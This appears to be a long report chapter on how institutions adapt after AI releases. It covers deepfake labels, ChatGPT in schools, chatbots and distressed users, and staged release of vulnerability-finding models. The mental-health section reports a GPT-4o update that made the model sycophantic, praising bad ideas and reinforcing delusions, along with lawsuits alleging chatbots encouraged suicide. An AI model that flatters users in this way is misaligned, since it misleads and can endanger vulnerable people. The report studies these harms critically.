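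Labelling can vary within a single campaign. A parody of Trump as a baby carried YouTube's notice about altered or synthetic content, but an AI attack video from Senator John Cornyn, which showed a Republican rival as a "show dog", had no disclosure (Texas Tribune, 2026). In Oregon, officials are investigating whether Jonathan Lockwood, a congressional candidate who lost the primary in May, broke a two-year-old disclosure law (OPB, 2026).

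Labels also depend more than their supporters suggest on viewers noticing and understanding them. Voters typically don't notice disclaimers in adverts, according to research cited by Michigan Public. Those who do may misread them. A researcher who compared two states' wording told Marketplace (2024) that people generally thought of AI only if the label mentioned it. Those who saw Michigan's label, which uses the word "manipulated", generally assumed ordinary video editing. Even a label that people understand may not stop a deepfake from influencing them. In experiments by Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, people who watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime often still treated it as evidence of guilt after being warned that it was fake and believing the warning.

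Platforms could use provenance records to decide what to show, as email providers do with signatures. Protection from fakes would then no longer depend on the viewer, but platforms would again be restricting political speech. Scott Brennen, who studies laws on political deepfakes, told Michigan Public that lawmakers should regulate the deception, whether someone produced it with AI, Photoshop or an actor.

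### Who learns and who doesn't

Nearly four years after cheap voice cloning reached the public, nobody has measured an effect on an election from any defence against political deepfakes, so the adaptation lag has not ended. But some people have learned a good deal. Frequent chatbot users can recognise chatbot prose. Campaign consultants learned in 2024 that they could face a ruinous fine for an anonymous fake of a president. In 2026 they learned that they would probably face no penalty for an advert that was openly artificial.

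People who rarely use AI still encounter deepfakes, but they don't get the practice that comes from using it. This group includes most people in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. There is little evidence that seeing fakes in a news feed teaches people to recognise them, since viewers seldom find out which videos were false. By contrast, the annotators who did so well at recognising AI-written text had spent months knowing exactly which sentences the machine wrote.

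The effect of a fake also depends on its target. Reporters and fact-checkers respond to a fake of Biden or Talarico within hours, so voters don't need to detect it themselves. The Reuters Institute suggests that AI content could have a stronger effect where few other messages circulate. A school board candidate in a town without a newspaper can only deny a fake, and voters who have heard a lot about deepfakes may not know whether to believe the fake or the denial.

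## ChatGPT in schools and universities

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, partway through the school year, and schools had no time to prepare. A student could now paste in an essay question and get a passable answer within seconds, for free.

ChatGPT's sudden release makes education the closest thing to a natural experiment on iterative deployment. Every school faced the same product from the same day, and repeated surveys have since tracked how quickly students adopted it and institutions responded. There is no control group, though, because no comparable set of schools had students who couldn't get ChatGPT. The pandemic also complicates comparisons with earlier years, since it had disrupted learning and moved many university exams online.

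### Students moved first

The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank, has published three annual surveys of undergraduates. The figures below come from Freeman (2025), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2025*, and Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*:

| Share of UK undergraduates who | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI for any purpose | 66% | 92% | 95% |
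| Used generative AI to help with assessed work | 53% | 88% | 94% |
| Put AI-written text straight into assessed work | 3% | 8% | 12% |
| Said assessment had changed a lot because of AI | – | 56% | 65% |

HEPI changed polling companies after the first survey, which may explain part of the jump between 2024 and 2025. Most students used AI to explain concepts, and about half used it to summarise articles. Far fewer handed in AI-written text unedited, but that share quadrupled in two years. Universities were slower to change at first. In the 2024 survey, which worded the question differently, only 9% of students said assessment had changed more than "a little".

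American teachers also began using generative AI before many of their schools had offered training or written policies on it. Campos and Singleton (2026), in *AI Diffusion Gaps*, surveyed 1,254 school principals between December 2025 and February 2026. The share who said their teachers used generative AI rose from 6% in June 2022 to about 20% a year later and 90% in June 2025. By June 2025, 64% of schools had given staff at least some training in it, and at the time of the survey 58% had no written policy. The principals were recalling events up to three and a half years old, so the early figures are rough.

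Few of these schools ban AI outright. Of the principals, 48% encourage students to use it within rules and 46% discourage it without banning it. Charlotte-Mecklenburg, a large district in North Carolina, is an exception. According to CRPE's *Districts and AI*, it kept its ban on ChatGPT and most other AI tools in classrooms for 2025–26, while naming 30 schools to try approved ones. A classroom ban does little to stop students from using AI for homework, where most of the problem lies.

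Students often don't know what the rules are. In December 2025, three years after ChatGPT came out, only about a third of American middle and high school students said their school had a schoolwide rule on using AI for homework, K-12 Dive reports. Most state education agencies have avoided imposing one. *AI Early Adopters* (Dusseault, Haderlein and colleagues, 2026) describes the states' approaches as mostly ad hoc and reactive, although a 2025 Ohio law requires every district to adopt an AI policy.

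### Why detectors failed

Software companies offered schools a quicker solution, automatic detection of AI-written text. OpenAI's own detector recognised only 26% of AI-written text, and the company quietly withdrew it because of its low accuracy. Its GPT-2 detector had a detection rate of about 95% in 2019, but OpenAI had expected text from larger models to be harder to detect.

Turnitin, whose software many universities use to collect and mark essays, at first said its detector caught 97% of ChatGPT's writing and wrongly flagged fewer than 1 in 100 human texts. After the release, Turnitin found that real use was "yielding different results from our lab", with more false alarms when the detector found only a little AI writing in a document. Another company, GPTZero, said that nobody should use its detector to punish students. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 2,000 false accusations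 a year at a university where 20,000 students each write ten essays without AI.

Detectors also wrongly flagged non-native English writers more often. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven popular detectors on human-written essays: 91 practice essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, taken from a Chinese education forum, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors made almost no mistakes on the American essays, but on average they called 61% of the TOEFL essays AI-generated. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven, according to Liang's *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025).

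The likely reason is perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the next word of a text. Chatbots favour likely words, so their writing tends to have low perplexity, and a detector can treat that as a sign of AI. People who write in a second language with a limited vocabulary also choose likely words. Liang and colleagues tested this explanation by having ChatGPT reword the essays. The detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after it made their vocabulary sound more native, and wrongly flagged more of the American essays after it simplified theirs.

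A student could therefore use AI to avoid a false accusation, and cheats could use it in much the same way to avoid detection. Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT write college admission essays and then told it to "elevate" them with literary language. The best detection rate fell from 100% to 13% after the rewrite.

The two groups of writers differed in age and task as well as language, and companies have updated their detectors since 2023. But the rewording tests changed the vocabulary of the same essays, so the choice of essays alone can't easily explain the bias.

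AI detectors have changed how honest students write. One student told HEPI of the "anxiety of avoiding certain words in essays because it might flag up as AI". In RAND's 2025 surveys, about half of American students worried about being falsely accused, according to eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace?* (2026).

### Sixty-three exam answers at Reading

Markers did no better without software. *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) describes a study run in the summer of 2023 with the University of Reading's approval. The researchers entered 33 fictitious students for psychology exams there and used GPT-4 to write their 63 submissions for five modules. Markers received these along with 1,134 submissions from real students. Students took all the exams at home, with either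 2.5 hours for short answers or 8 hours for an essay. The researchers barely edited GPT-4's text, which should have made it easier to spot than a careful cheat's work.

The markers flagged four of the 63 AI submissions and mentioned AI for only two of those. They flagged none of the 17 essays. On average, the AI submissions scored just over five percentage points higher than the students' work, about half the width of a British degree class. The AI submissions scored lower only in the final-year module, which had just three of them.

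The sample of 63 came from one department and is small enough that the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 15%. Even at 15%, a student who cheated would probably not have been caught. Almost all of the markers knew that students might use ChatGPT, which was in the news daily and had been discussed in department meetings.

Scarfe and colleagues considered supervised, in-person exams a simple remedy, and many universities had already gone back to them. Others kept at-home exams because they cost less to run and suited students with health problems or outside responsibilities.

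There is now good evidence that supervision works. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) studied ALEKS, an online maths platform with more than four million students a year. Over 400 American colleges use its placement test to decide which maths course a new student can take, and students sit the test with or without a supervisor. The study compared word problems, which a student can copy into a chatbot in seconds, with graph problems, which require reading a plot and moving parts of it on the screen.

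After ChatGPT's release, students taking unsupervised tests gradually spent less time on word problems. By the end of the period, that time had fallen by 11.6% relative to graph problems. There was no such change in supervised tests. On a randomly assigned set of questions, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem (right answers divided by wrong ones) rose by 85% in unsupervised tests and fell by 25% in supervised tests, again relative to graph problems.

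Supervision is therefore a defence with a measured effect, and it doesn't depend on how well the latest model writes. But it protects only the grade, not the learning. Supervised scores fell apparently because students had learned less beforehand, which supervision couldn't prevent.

### Whether students learn less

The same platform's records of ordinary practice suggest how this happened. Between ChatGPT's release and autumn 2025, time spent on word problems, relative to graph problems, fell by 27% among college students, 31% among high school students, and 9% among middle school students. There was no detectable change among fifth-graders, who have less freedom to use a chatbot unsupervised.

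The size of the learning loss is less certain. The 25% fall in the odds could plausibly be anything from 2% to 44%. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* wrongly equates it with a drop from about 80% to 60% in the share of correct answers. Cutting the odds by a quarter would take a student from 80% correct (4 to 1) to 75% (3 to 1). The smaller estimate deserves more trust because it compares each question with itself over time and uses graph problems as a check, whereas the drop to 60% comes from raw averages.

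Rismanchian and colleagues also did not observe AI use directly but inferred it from the pattern in their data. Their data on practice and on placement tests came from different groups of students. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. Still, it is hard to think of another cause whose effect would be limited to questions a chatbot can easily answer and would reverse when a supervisor is present.

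*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports similar evidence from a randomised trial of maths practice with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Some students used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but gave hints prepared by teachers and withheld the answer. A control group had no AI. On practice problems, students with GPT Base did 48% better than the control group, and those with GPT Tutor did 127% better. In a later exam without AI, the GPT Base group did 17% worse than the control group, a loss that was largely absent among students who had used GPT Tutor.

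However, an experiment at Middlebury College in Vermont found the opposite effect. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half of the laboratory sessions allowed AI and half prohibited it. All students then immediately took a test without AI. Those who had been allowed to use it earlier scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other group, which averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead.

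The fixed one-hour session probably explains much of the difference from ALEKS. The Middlebury students couldn't leave early, so those who saved time on writing spent it on reading. At home, a student who finishes quickly can stop working. Students who asked the chatbot to explain things kept their gains, while those who had it write the essay did not. That comparison is weak because the second group was only 9% of the AI users, or about seven students.

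Together, the three studies suggest that chatbots can help students who want to learn and make it easier for other students to avoid learning. Stephenson and Armstrong describe an experiment that compared four groups of medical students. The group that diagnosed cases with an AI tool and no feedback from a lecturer scored lowest and was the most confident.

OpenAI expects people to adjust once they have experienced a technology's downsides. American students seem to have noticed one. MeriTalk SLG's *AI use for homework jumps, schools urged to clarify rules* reports that 67% of the students RAND surveyed in December 2025 said using AI more for schoolwork would harm critical thinking, up more than 10 points in ten months. Over roughly the same period, the share using AI for homework rose from 48% to 62%. Heather Schwartz, who co-directs RAND's youth panel, pointed out to Education Week (2026)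 that believing AI harms your thinking doesn't prove that it does. But if students are right about the harm, noticing it hasn't been enough to make them use AI less.

### Training, and who waited for it

The most common institutional response in American schools has been to train teachers. RAND found that 23% of school districts had provided training on AI by autumn 2023 and 48% a year later. The share of teachers who reported attending at least one training session rose from 13% in 2023 to 42% in 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025, according to Education Week (2025).

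These figures measure activity, much of which wasn't meant as a defence. District leaders interviewed for RAND's *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms* (Diliberti, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) said they had focused more on getting teachers to use AI than on rules for students, mainly because AI could make teachers' jobs easier. Dusseault and colleagues report that 55% of teachers have now had some training, but only 2% have had a substantial amount. They also report that only 19% of students say a teacher has taught them how to use AI for schoolwork. In Education Week's spring 2026 survey, 37% of teachers were only slightly eager, or not eager at all, to learn more about using AI in their teaching.

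Poorer schools have waited longer for whatever benefit training brings:

| RAND's measure | Low poverty | High poverty |
|---|---|---|
| Principals reporting any guidance on AI, 2023–24 | 25% | 13% |
| Districts that had trained teachers, autumn 2024 | 67% | 39% |
| Districts expected to have trained teachers, autumn 2025 | 87% | 62% |

The figures for autumn 2025 appear to be projections from districts' plans, although Dusseault and colleagues present them as results. Districts have fallen short of their plans before. In autumn 2023, their answers implied that 60% would have trained their teachers by summer 2024, but only 48% had done so by autumn 2024. Even if the projections came true, high-poverty districts in 2025 would have been slightly below the level that low-poverty districts had reached in 2024.

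Campos and Singleton gave schools a combined score for policies, training, tools and guidance, and found that schools with more disadvantaged students scored somewhat lower. Among public schools, district size accounted for about a third of this gap, while spending per pupil explained little of it. A large district can write one policy and run one course for a hundred schools. Private schools scored lower than ordinary public ones, perhaps because many of them have no district office to provide policies and training.

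Supervision may widen the gap between institutions. Rismanchian and colleagues warn that under-resourced institutions would find universal supervision hardest to afford, and suggest setting more tasks that a chatbot can't easily do. That would be cheaper, but it might not work for long. Graph problems were hard to do with AI in their study because a student had to read an image and manipulate it on the screen, and newer models can read images and operate a browser. A school that redesigned its coursework around the weaknesses of the 2023 models would have to keep revising it as models improved.

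### What the release set off

The case for iterative deployment is stronger here than in the history of deepfakes. GPT-2 became public in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, but there is little sign that schools prepared for either. Within about three years of ChatGPT's release, two-thirds of British undergraduates said that assessment had changed a lot, and most American schools had given staff at least some training. A laboratory report would probably not have led so many institutions to act so quickly. Real use also revealed how many students were cutting their practice short, though it took years of records from students working unsupervised to show this. A short test could easily have missed it. The Middlebury experiment, for example, kept students in their seats and found that AI helped them learn.

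However, schools could have learned some of this without a mass release. Scarfe and colleagues needed only a model, some exam questions and markers who didn't know about the test. OpenAI could have arranged the same experiment with a few universities before it released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the result would have given exam offices a reason to act. Bastani and colleagues studied fewer than 1,000 students and found both a harm and a way to reduce it. Their study was about the scale of the limited trials that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend. Universities might not have acted on such warnings, though, since some moved slowly even after the public had ChatGPT.

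The adaptation lag depends on the harm. Supervised exams were already in use, so they protected grades from the first day. Universities that had moved their exams home during the pandemic had to reverse that decision first, and there is no good count of how many did so or when. For the loss of learning, the lag is about four years so far and still growing. AI tutors that withhold the answer worked in a trial, but Campos and Singleton found that 76% of the principals they surveyed had no contract for any AI tutor, and students who have one can still use an ordinary chatbot instead.

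Students can graduate before their schools adapt to ChatGPT. Someone who began a three-year degree in England in September 2022 had ChatGPT from the first term and graduated in summer 2025, while universities were still changing how they assessed students. An American who started high school that autumn graduated in 2026, probably from a school with no written policy on AI.

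## Chatbots and users in mental distress

Some people in mental distress confide in chatbots, and plaintiffs in dozens of lawsuits allege that the replies made matters worse. OpenAI could see this harm far better than schools could see how students used ChatGPT, because the harm arose in the conversations themselves. A company that runs a chatbot holds the records of those conversations and can change the replies for every user within hours, so developers should be able to learn from deployment at least as quickly here as anywhere else.

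### The first lawsuits

In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, a service whose users chat with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that he had become dependent on one of the characters. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025. Two months later, it agreed to settle with Garcia and other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to her son's death.

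The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that over months of conversation, ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life. OpenAI denies responsibility and told the court that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. ChatGPT could have done both over that many months. When the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on.

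In November 2025, lawyers filed seven more suits on behalf of six adults and a teenager. They say some of the seven had no earlier mental health problems (Fortune, 2025). The Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), which represents the plaintiffs, alleges that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o out without proper testing. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 coordinated suits in California by December 2026. One plaintiff is Charbel Habib, a father in Lebanon whose 15-year-old son died (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI is responsible for any of the deaths.

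### The update that flattered users

OpenAI's clearest mistake came to light much faster than court cases proceed. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic. The model praised bad ideas, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this probably happened. In training, the company scores a model's replies on several signals, such as correctness and safety, and adjusts the model to give more replies that score well. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a signal. Users often like agreeable replies, and OpenAI thinks the added ratings and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

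A small increase in the weight given to user ratings can make a flattering reply outscore a frank one. Suppose the frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the frank reply scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests required for launch measured flattery. OpenAI released the update, and users soon complained that ChatGPT was supporting what VentureBeat (2025) called "outright delusions". OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

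This case shows how quickly a developer can learn from deployment, since OpenAI finished rolling back the update five days after the rollout began. It also shows a weakness of the limited trials that Guerreiro and colleagues favour. OpenAI's trial was misleading because it measured whether people liked the update. Spam reports improved email filters because users dislike spam, but here users rewarded behaviour that could hurt some of them, so their feedback made the product worse.

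The rollback also left GPT-4o in place. Raine had died two weeks before the faulty update, so that update cannot explain his death. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users protested that they had lost a friend, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. It removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Users' dependence on the model, one of the harms at issue, also made it harder to withdraw.

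### How many users are in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many users show signs of distress in a given week (OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025)). The third column applies its percentages to 800 million weekly users, as The Decoder did:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (including implicit signs) |
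| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the rates had not changed, about 1.35 million people a week would show signs of suicidal planning.

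These numbers are rough, as OpenAI says. The software that looks for these signs has the same trouble with rare cases as the GPT-2 detector. Suppose 0.07% of users are in crisis, and the software catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand other users. It would flag 0.16% of all users, more than twice the true share, and nearly two-thirds of those would be false alarms. It could also miss people who hide their distress.

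Even perfect counts would show only how many people in distress use ChatGPT. At the worldwide average of about 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, roughly 80,000 out of 900 million people would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect, and some of them would have talked to a chatbot beforehand. People may turn to ChatGPT because they are already unwell. The 1.2 million may also include people ChatGPT persuaded to call a helpline.

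To show that chatbots cause mental distress, researchers would need to know how users were doing before they started and how similar people fared without a chatbot. A four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, published in March 2025, only partly met these requirements. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation. The heaviest users ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it.

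### Whether the safeguards work

OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025 and planned to send conversations showing acute distress to slower reasoning models, which it had found followed safety guidelines more consistently. It later added a tool that predicts users' ages and gives the more protective version to anyone whose age it can't confidently establish, according to Sky News' *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI* (2026).

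In May 2026, OpenAI announced "safety summaries", described in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). If a user shows signs of serious risk, another model writes a short factual note that ChatGPT can consult in later conversations for a limited time. A request that looks harmless on its own may be concerning given what the same person wrote the day before.

OpenAI has published several measurements of these changes:

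- In October 2025 it estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut faulty replies in real conversations by 65% for suicide and self-harm, 65% for other mental health problems and about 80% for emotional reliance, all compared with the version of 15 August.
- Clinicians who reviewed replies to difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another in only 71% to 77% of cases.
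- In May 2026 it reported that safe replies in long test conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It gave no starting rates, and a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

These figures all describe what ChatGPT wrote and don't show what happened to the people who read it. Better replies presumably help, but someone who gets a careful answer may rephrase the question or open another company's chatbot.

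The most detailed outside test is less encouraging. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 with stronger protections and alerts for parents. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the watchdog group Common Sense Media, is based on more than 4,000 prompts from before and after the launch. The product still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but other protections failed and some got worse. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, but no alert arrived. If alerts worked a quarter of the time, there would be only a 3% chance of 12 failures in a row. Results may differ for real teenagers' accounts, though, because the testers used new accounts and invented crises. AsiaOne's *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that OpenAI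 objected to the group's testing.

Parental controls also don't protect teenagers whose parents never link an account, or the adults who brought most of the November 2025 suits. Zaremba wrote in mid-2026 that the world still needed stronger evidence on how AI affects young people. There is no published evidence that any safeguard has reduced suicides, hospital admissions or delusions. The adaptation lag, counted from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, is therefore four years and growing.

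OpenAI could probably shorten it. A company that introduces features to some users before others could choose the order at random and ask volunteers in both groups about their health. Because a gradual rollout already delays safeguards for some users, the company wouldn't have to withhold a promising one just for a study, which would be hard to defend.

### Legislators and attorneys general

The deaths prompted new laws within about a year of Garcia's lawsuit. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. California's law, which applied from January 2026, has similar requirements. It also requires break reminders for children and lets injured users sue. From July 2027, operators must also report to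 the state how often they referred users to crisis services. Like the platforms' counts of deleted accounts, these reports will measure companies' activity rather than its effect on users.

In September 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry and ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. In December, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies to demand stronger safeguards and more testing (ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*). Kentucky then sued Character.AI, which was the first state action over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026).

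On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused the company and Altman of ignoring safety warnings from inside and outside the company, PBS reported. The complaint also uses OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become too agreeable, according to PPC Land. The admission is fair evidence, but using it in a lawsuit gives companies a reason to publish less about their mistakes, and iterative deployment is supposed to spread the lessons from those mistakes.

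On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. They accuse the company of calling ChatGPT safe while the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also object to the collection of children's data and to features that mimic human emotion, which they say build dependency.

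The eight states suing OpenAI are relying mainly on consumer-protection law, so the cases may depend on whether OpenAI told the truth about its product. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that New Mexico won $942 million from Meta this way. The states want penalties, changes to ChatGPT, and a ban on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

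OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", would keep adding to them, and wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules. It will probably also argue that ChatGPT's replies are protected speech and that the people harmed were already in crisis. All the incidents in the complaints may predate ChatGPT for Teens, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), though the states doubt that the current version is any safer.

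### What OpenAI could have known

People were confiding in chatbots long before ChatGPT. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a simple program that turned users' statements into questions. He was disturbed by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it, even when they knew how it worked.

Flattery in language models was also a known problem. In December 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them, and that training on human preferences did not remove the tendency. They tested for it by asking the same question on behalf of users with different stated views and checking whether the answer changed. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found flattery in five leading AI assistants. They traced part of it to human raters, who sometimes preferred a well-written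 flattering reply to a correct one, which is close to what went wrong in April 2025.

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. OpenAI had been researching emotional reliance and had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, but its launch tests covered neither.

Public use revealed how many people would ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI says had become far more common over the previous year, and how months of conversation would affect a few of them. Laboratory tests could not easily have predicted either. Yet even after April 2025, the company was slow to turn this evidence into tests. Its automated graders later rated replies to more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, and judged 92% of the updated GPT-5's replies acceptable, compared with 27% for the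 previous GPT-5. OpenAI had chosen conversations likely to cause failures, so the 27% is a poor guide to the model's performance in ordinary chats. But the company could have found the weakness before launching GPT-5 if it had written the test a few months sooner.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has since developed a way to discover more before release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method, called Deployment Simulation:

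1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each one off after a message from the user.
3. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
4. Use another model to look for new kinds of bad behaviour and count the known kinds.
5. After release, make the same counts on real conversations and compare.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the technical paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, covers about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models. Its main result concerns 13 cases in which the rate of some forbidden content, such as hate or extremism, changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulating deployment correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts, was right in 7.

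None of the 13 cases concerned self-harm, delusions or emotional reliance. For these, Williams and colleagues report the following rates of undesirable replies per 100,000, with GPT-5.2 as the older model and GPT-5.4 as the new one:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging harmful emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
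| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The forecast for emotional reliance was slightly below the old model's rate, but the actual rate was two and a half times as high. An OpenAI manager relying on the forecast would have seen no reason to delay the release. The smaller changes in the other two rows may be partly due to chance, since the rates for GPT-5.2 are based on a few dozen replies at most. Even the lowest rate in the last column, 3.7 per 100,000, equals 37,000 unsafe replies per billion.

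The rise in emotional reliance also weakens the claim that each release leaves people better prepared for the next. Five months earlier, OpenAI had reported an 80% fall in faulty replies of this kind. The two results are only roughly comparable, because OpenAI's figure was for ChatGPT's default model and Williams and colleagues studied the slower "Thinking" models. Still, improvements to one model evidently don't carry over automatically to its successors.

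Across all 20 behaviours studied for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming nothing would change. OpenAI finalised these forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The method can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and the conversations behind the lawsuits may well be rarer than that. It also replays only a single reply, whereas dependence builds up over weeks. OpenAI says simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments.

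Deployment Simulation would have had a good chance of catching the April 2025 update, because that model flattered people in reply after reply. But someone would have had to set the grading software to check for flattery, or the search for new behaviours would have had to detect it.

The method is the best technical evidence so far for learning from successive releases, because it depends on conversations with an earlier model, which a company launching its first chatbot would not have. But a company may not need hundreds of millions of users to get them. Williams and colleagues also made forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to publication. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data, and were right about which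 of two models behaved better 64% of the time.

A few volunteers can thus supply some of the information that OpenAI gets from mass use. But their conversations are a poor guide to how people in despair use chatbots, because people are less likely to confess suicidal thoughts when they know that strangers will read their messages. Researchers would learn more from private conversations, but OpenAI says that AI companies usually can't share them with outside evaluators. Independent researchers studying whether ChatGPT harms distressed users must therefore rely largely on OpenAI's own counts or on the conversations that bereaved families bring to court.

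## Releasing vulnerability-finding models to defenders first

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. It gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important programs, so they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Guerreiro and colleagues cite this limited test with approval. It is the closest thing to a trial of the main alternative to iterative deployment, because the defenders prepared without any public use of the model.

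### Flaws, patches and deadlines

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its owner never intended, such as read private files. People who find one normally report it privately to the program's maintainers, who publish a correction, called a patch. Everyone who runs the program then has to install it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the finder by convention makes the flaw public after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if the maintainers are quicker. The deadline puts pressure on slow maintainers, and the wait after a patch gives users time to update.

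Many users are slow to install patches. In March 2017, Microsoft published a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to lock more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. A patch can leave people who don't install it worse off, because attackers can study it to find the flaw.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher and former OpenAI board member Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time defenders have to prepare. She was responding to a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models away from malicious users indefinitely. Toner thinks this can't work for long. Training the best model takes more computing power every year, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly.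 A hacker needs only a model that is good enough, and a task that once needed a world-class data centre can often run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later.

The buffer therefore always runs out. Toner wants governments and companies to use it to prepare the operators of power grids and similar systems, and to build the best models into security software before attackers get equivalent ones. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, and researchers can do so by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. Toner acknowledges that it may still be too short, because AI may improve too fast or someone may find a technique that makes models that are already available much better at hacking.

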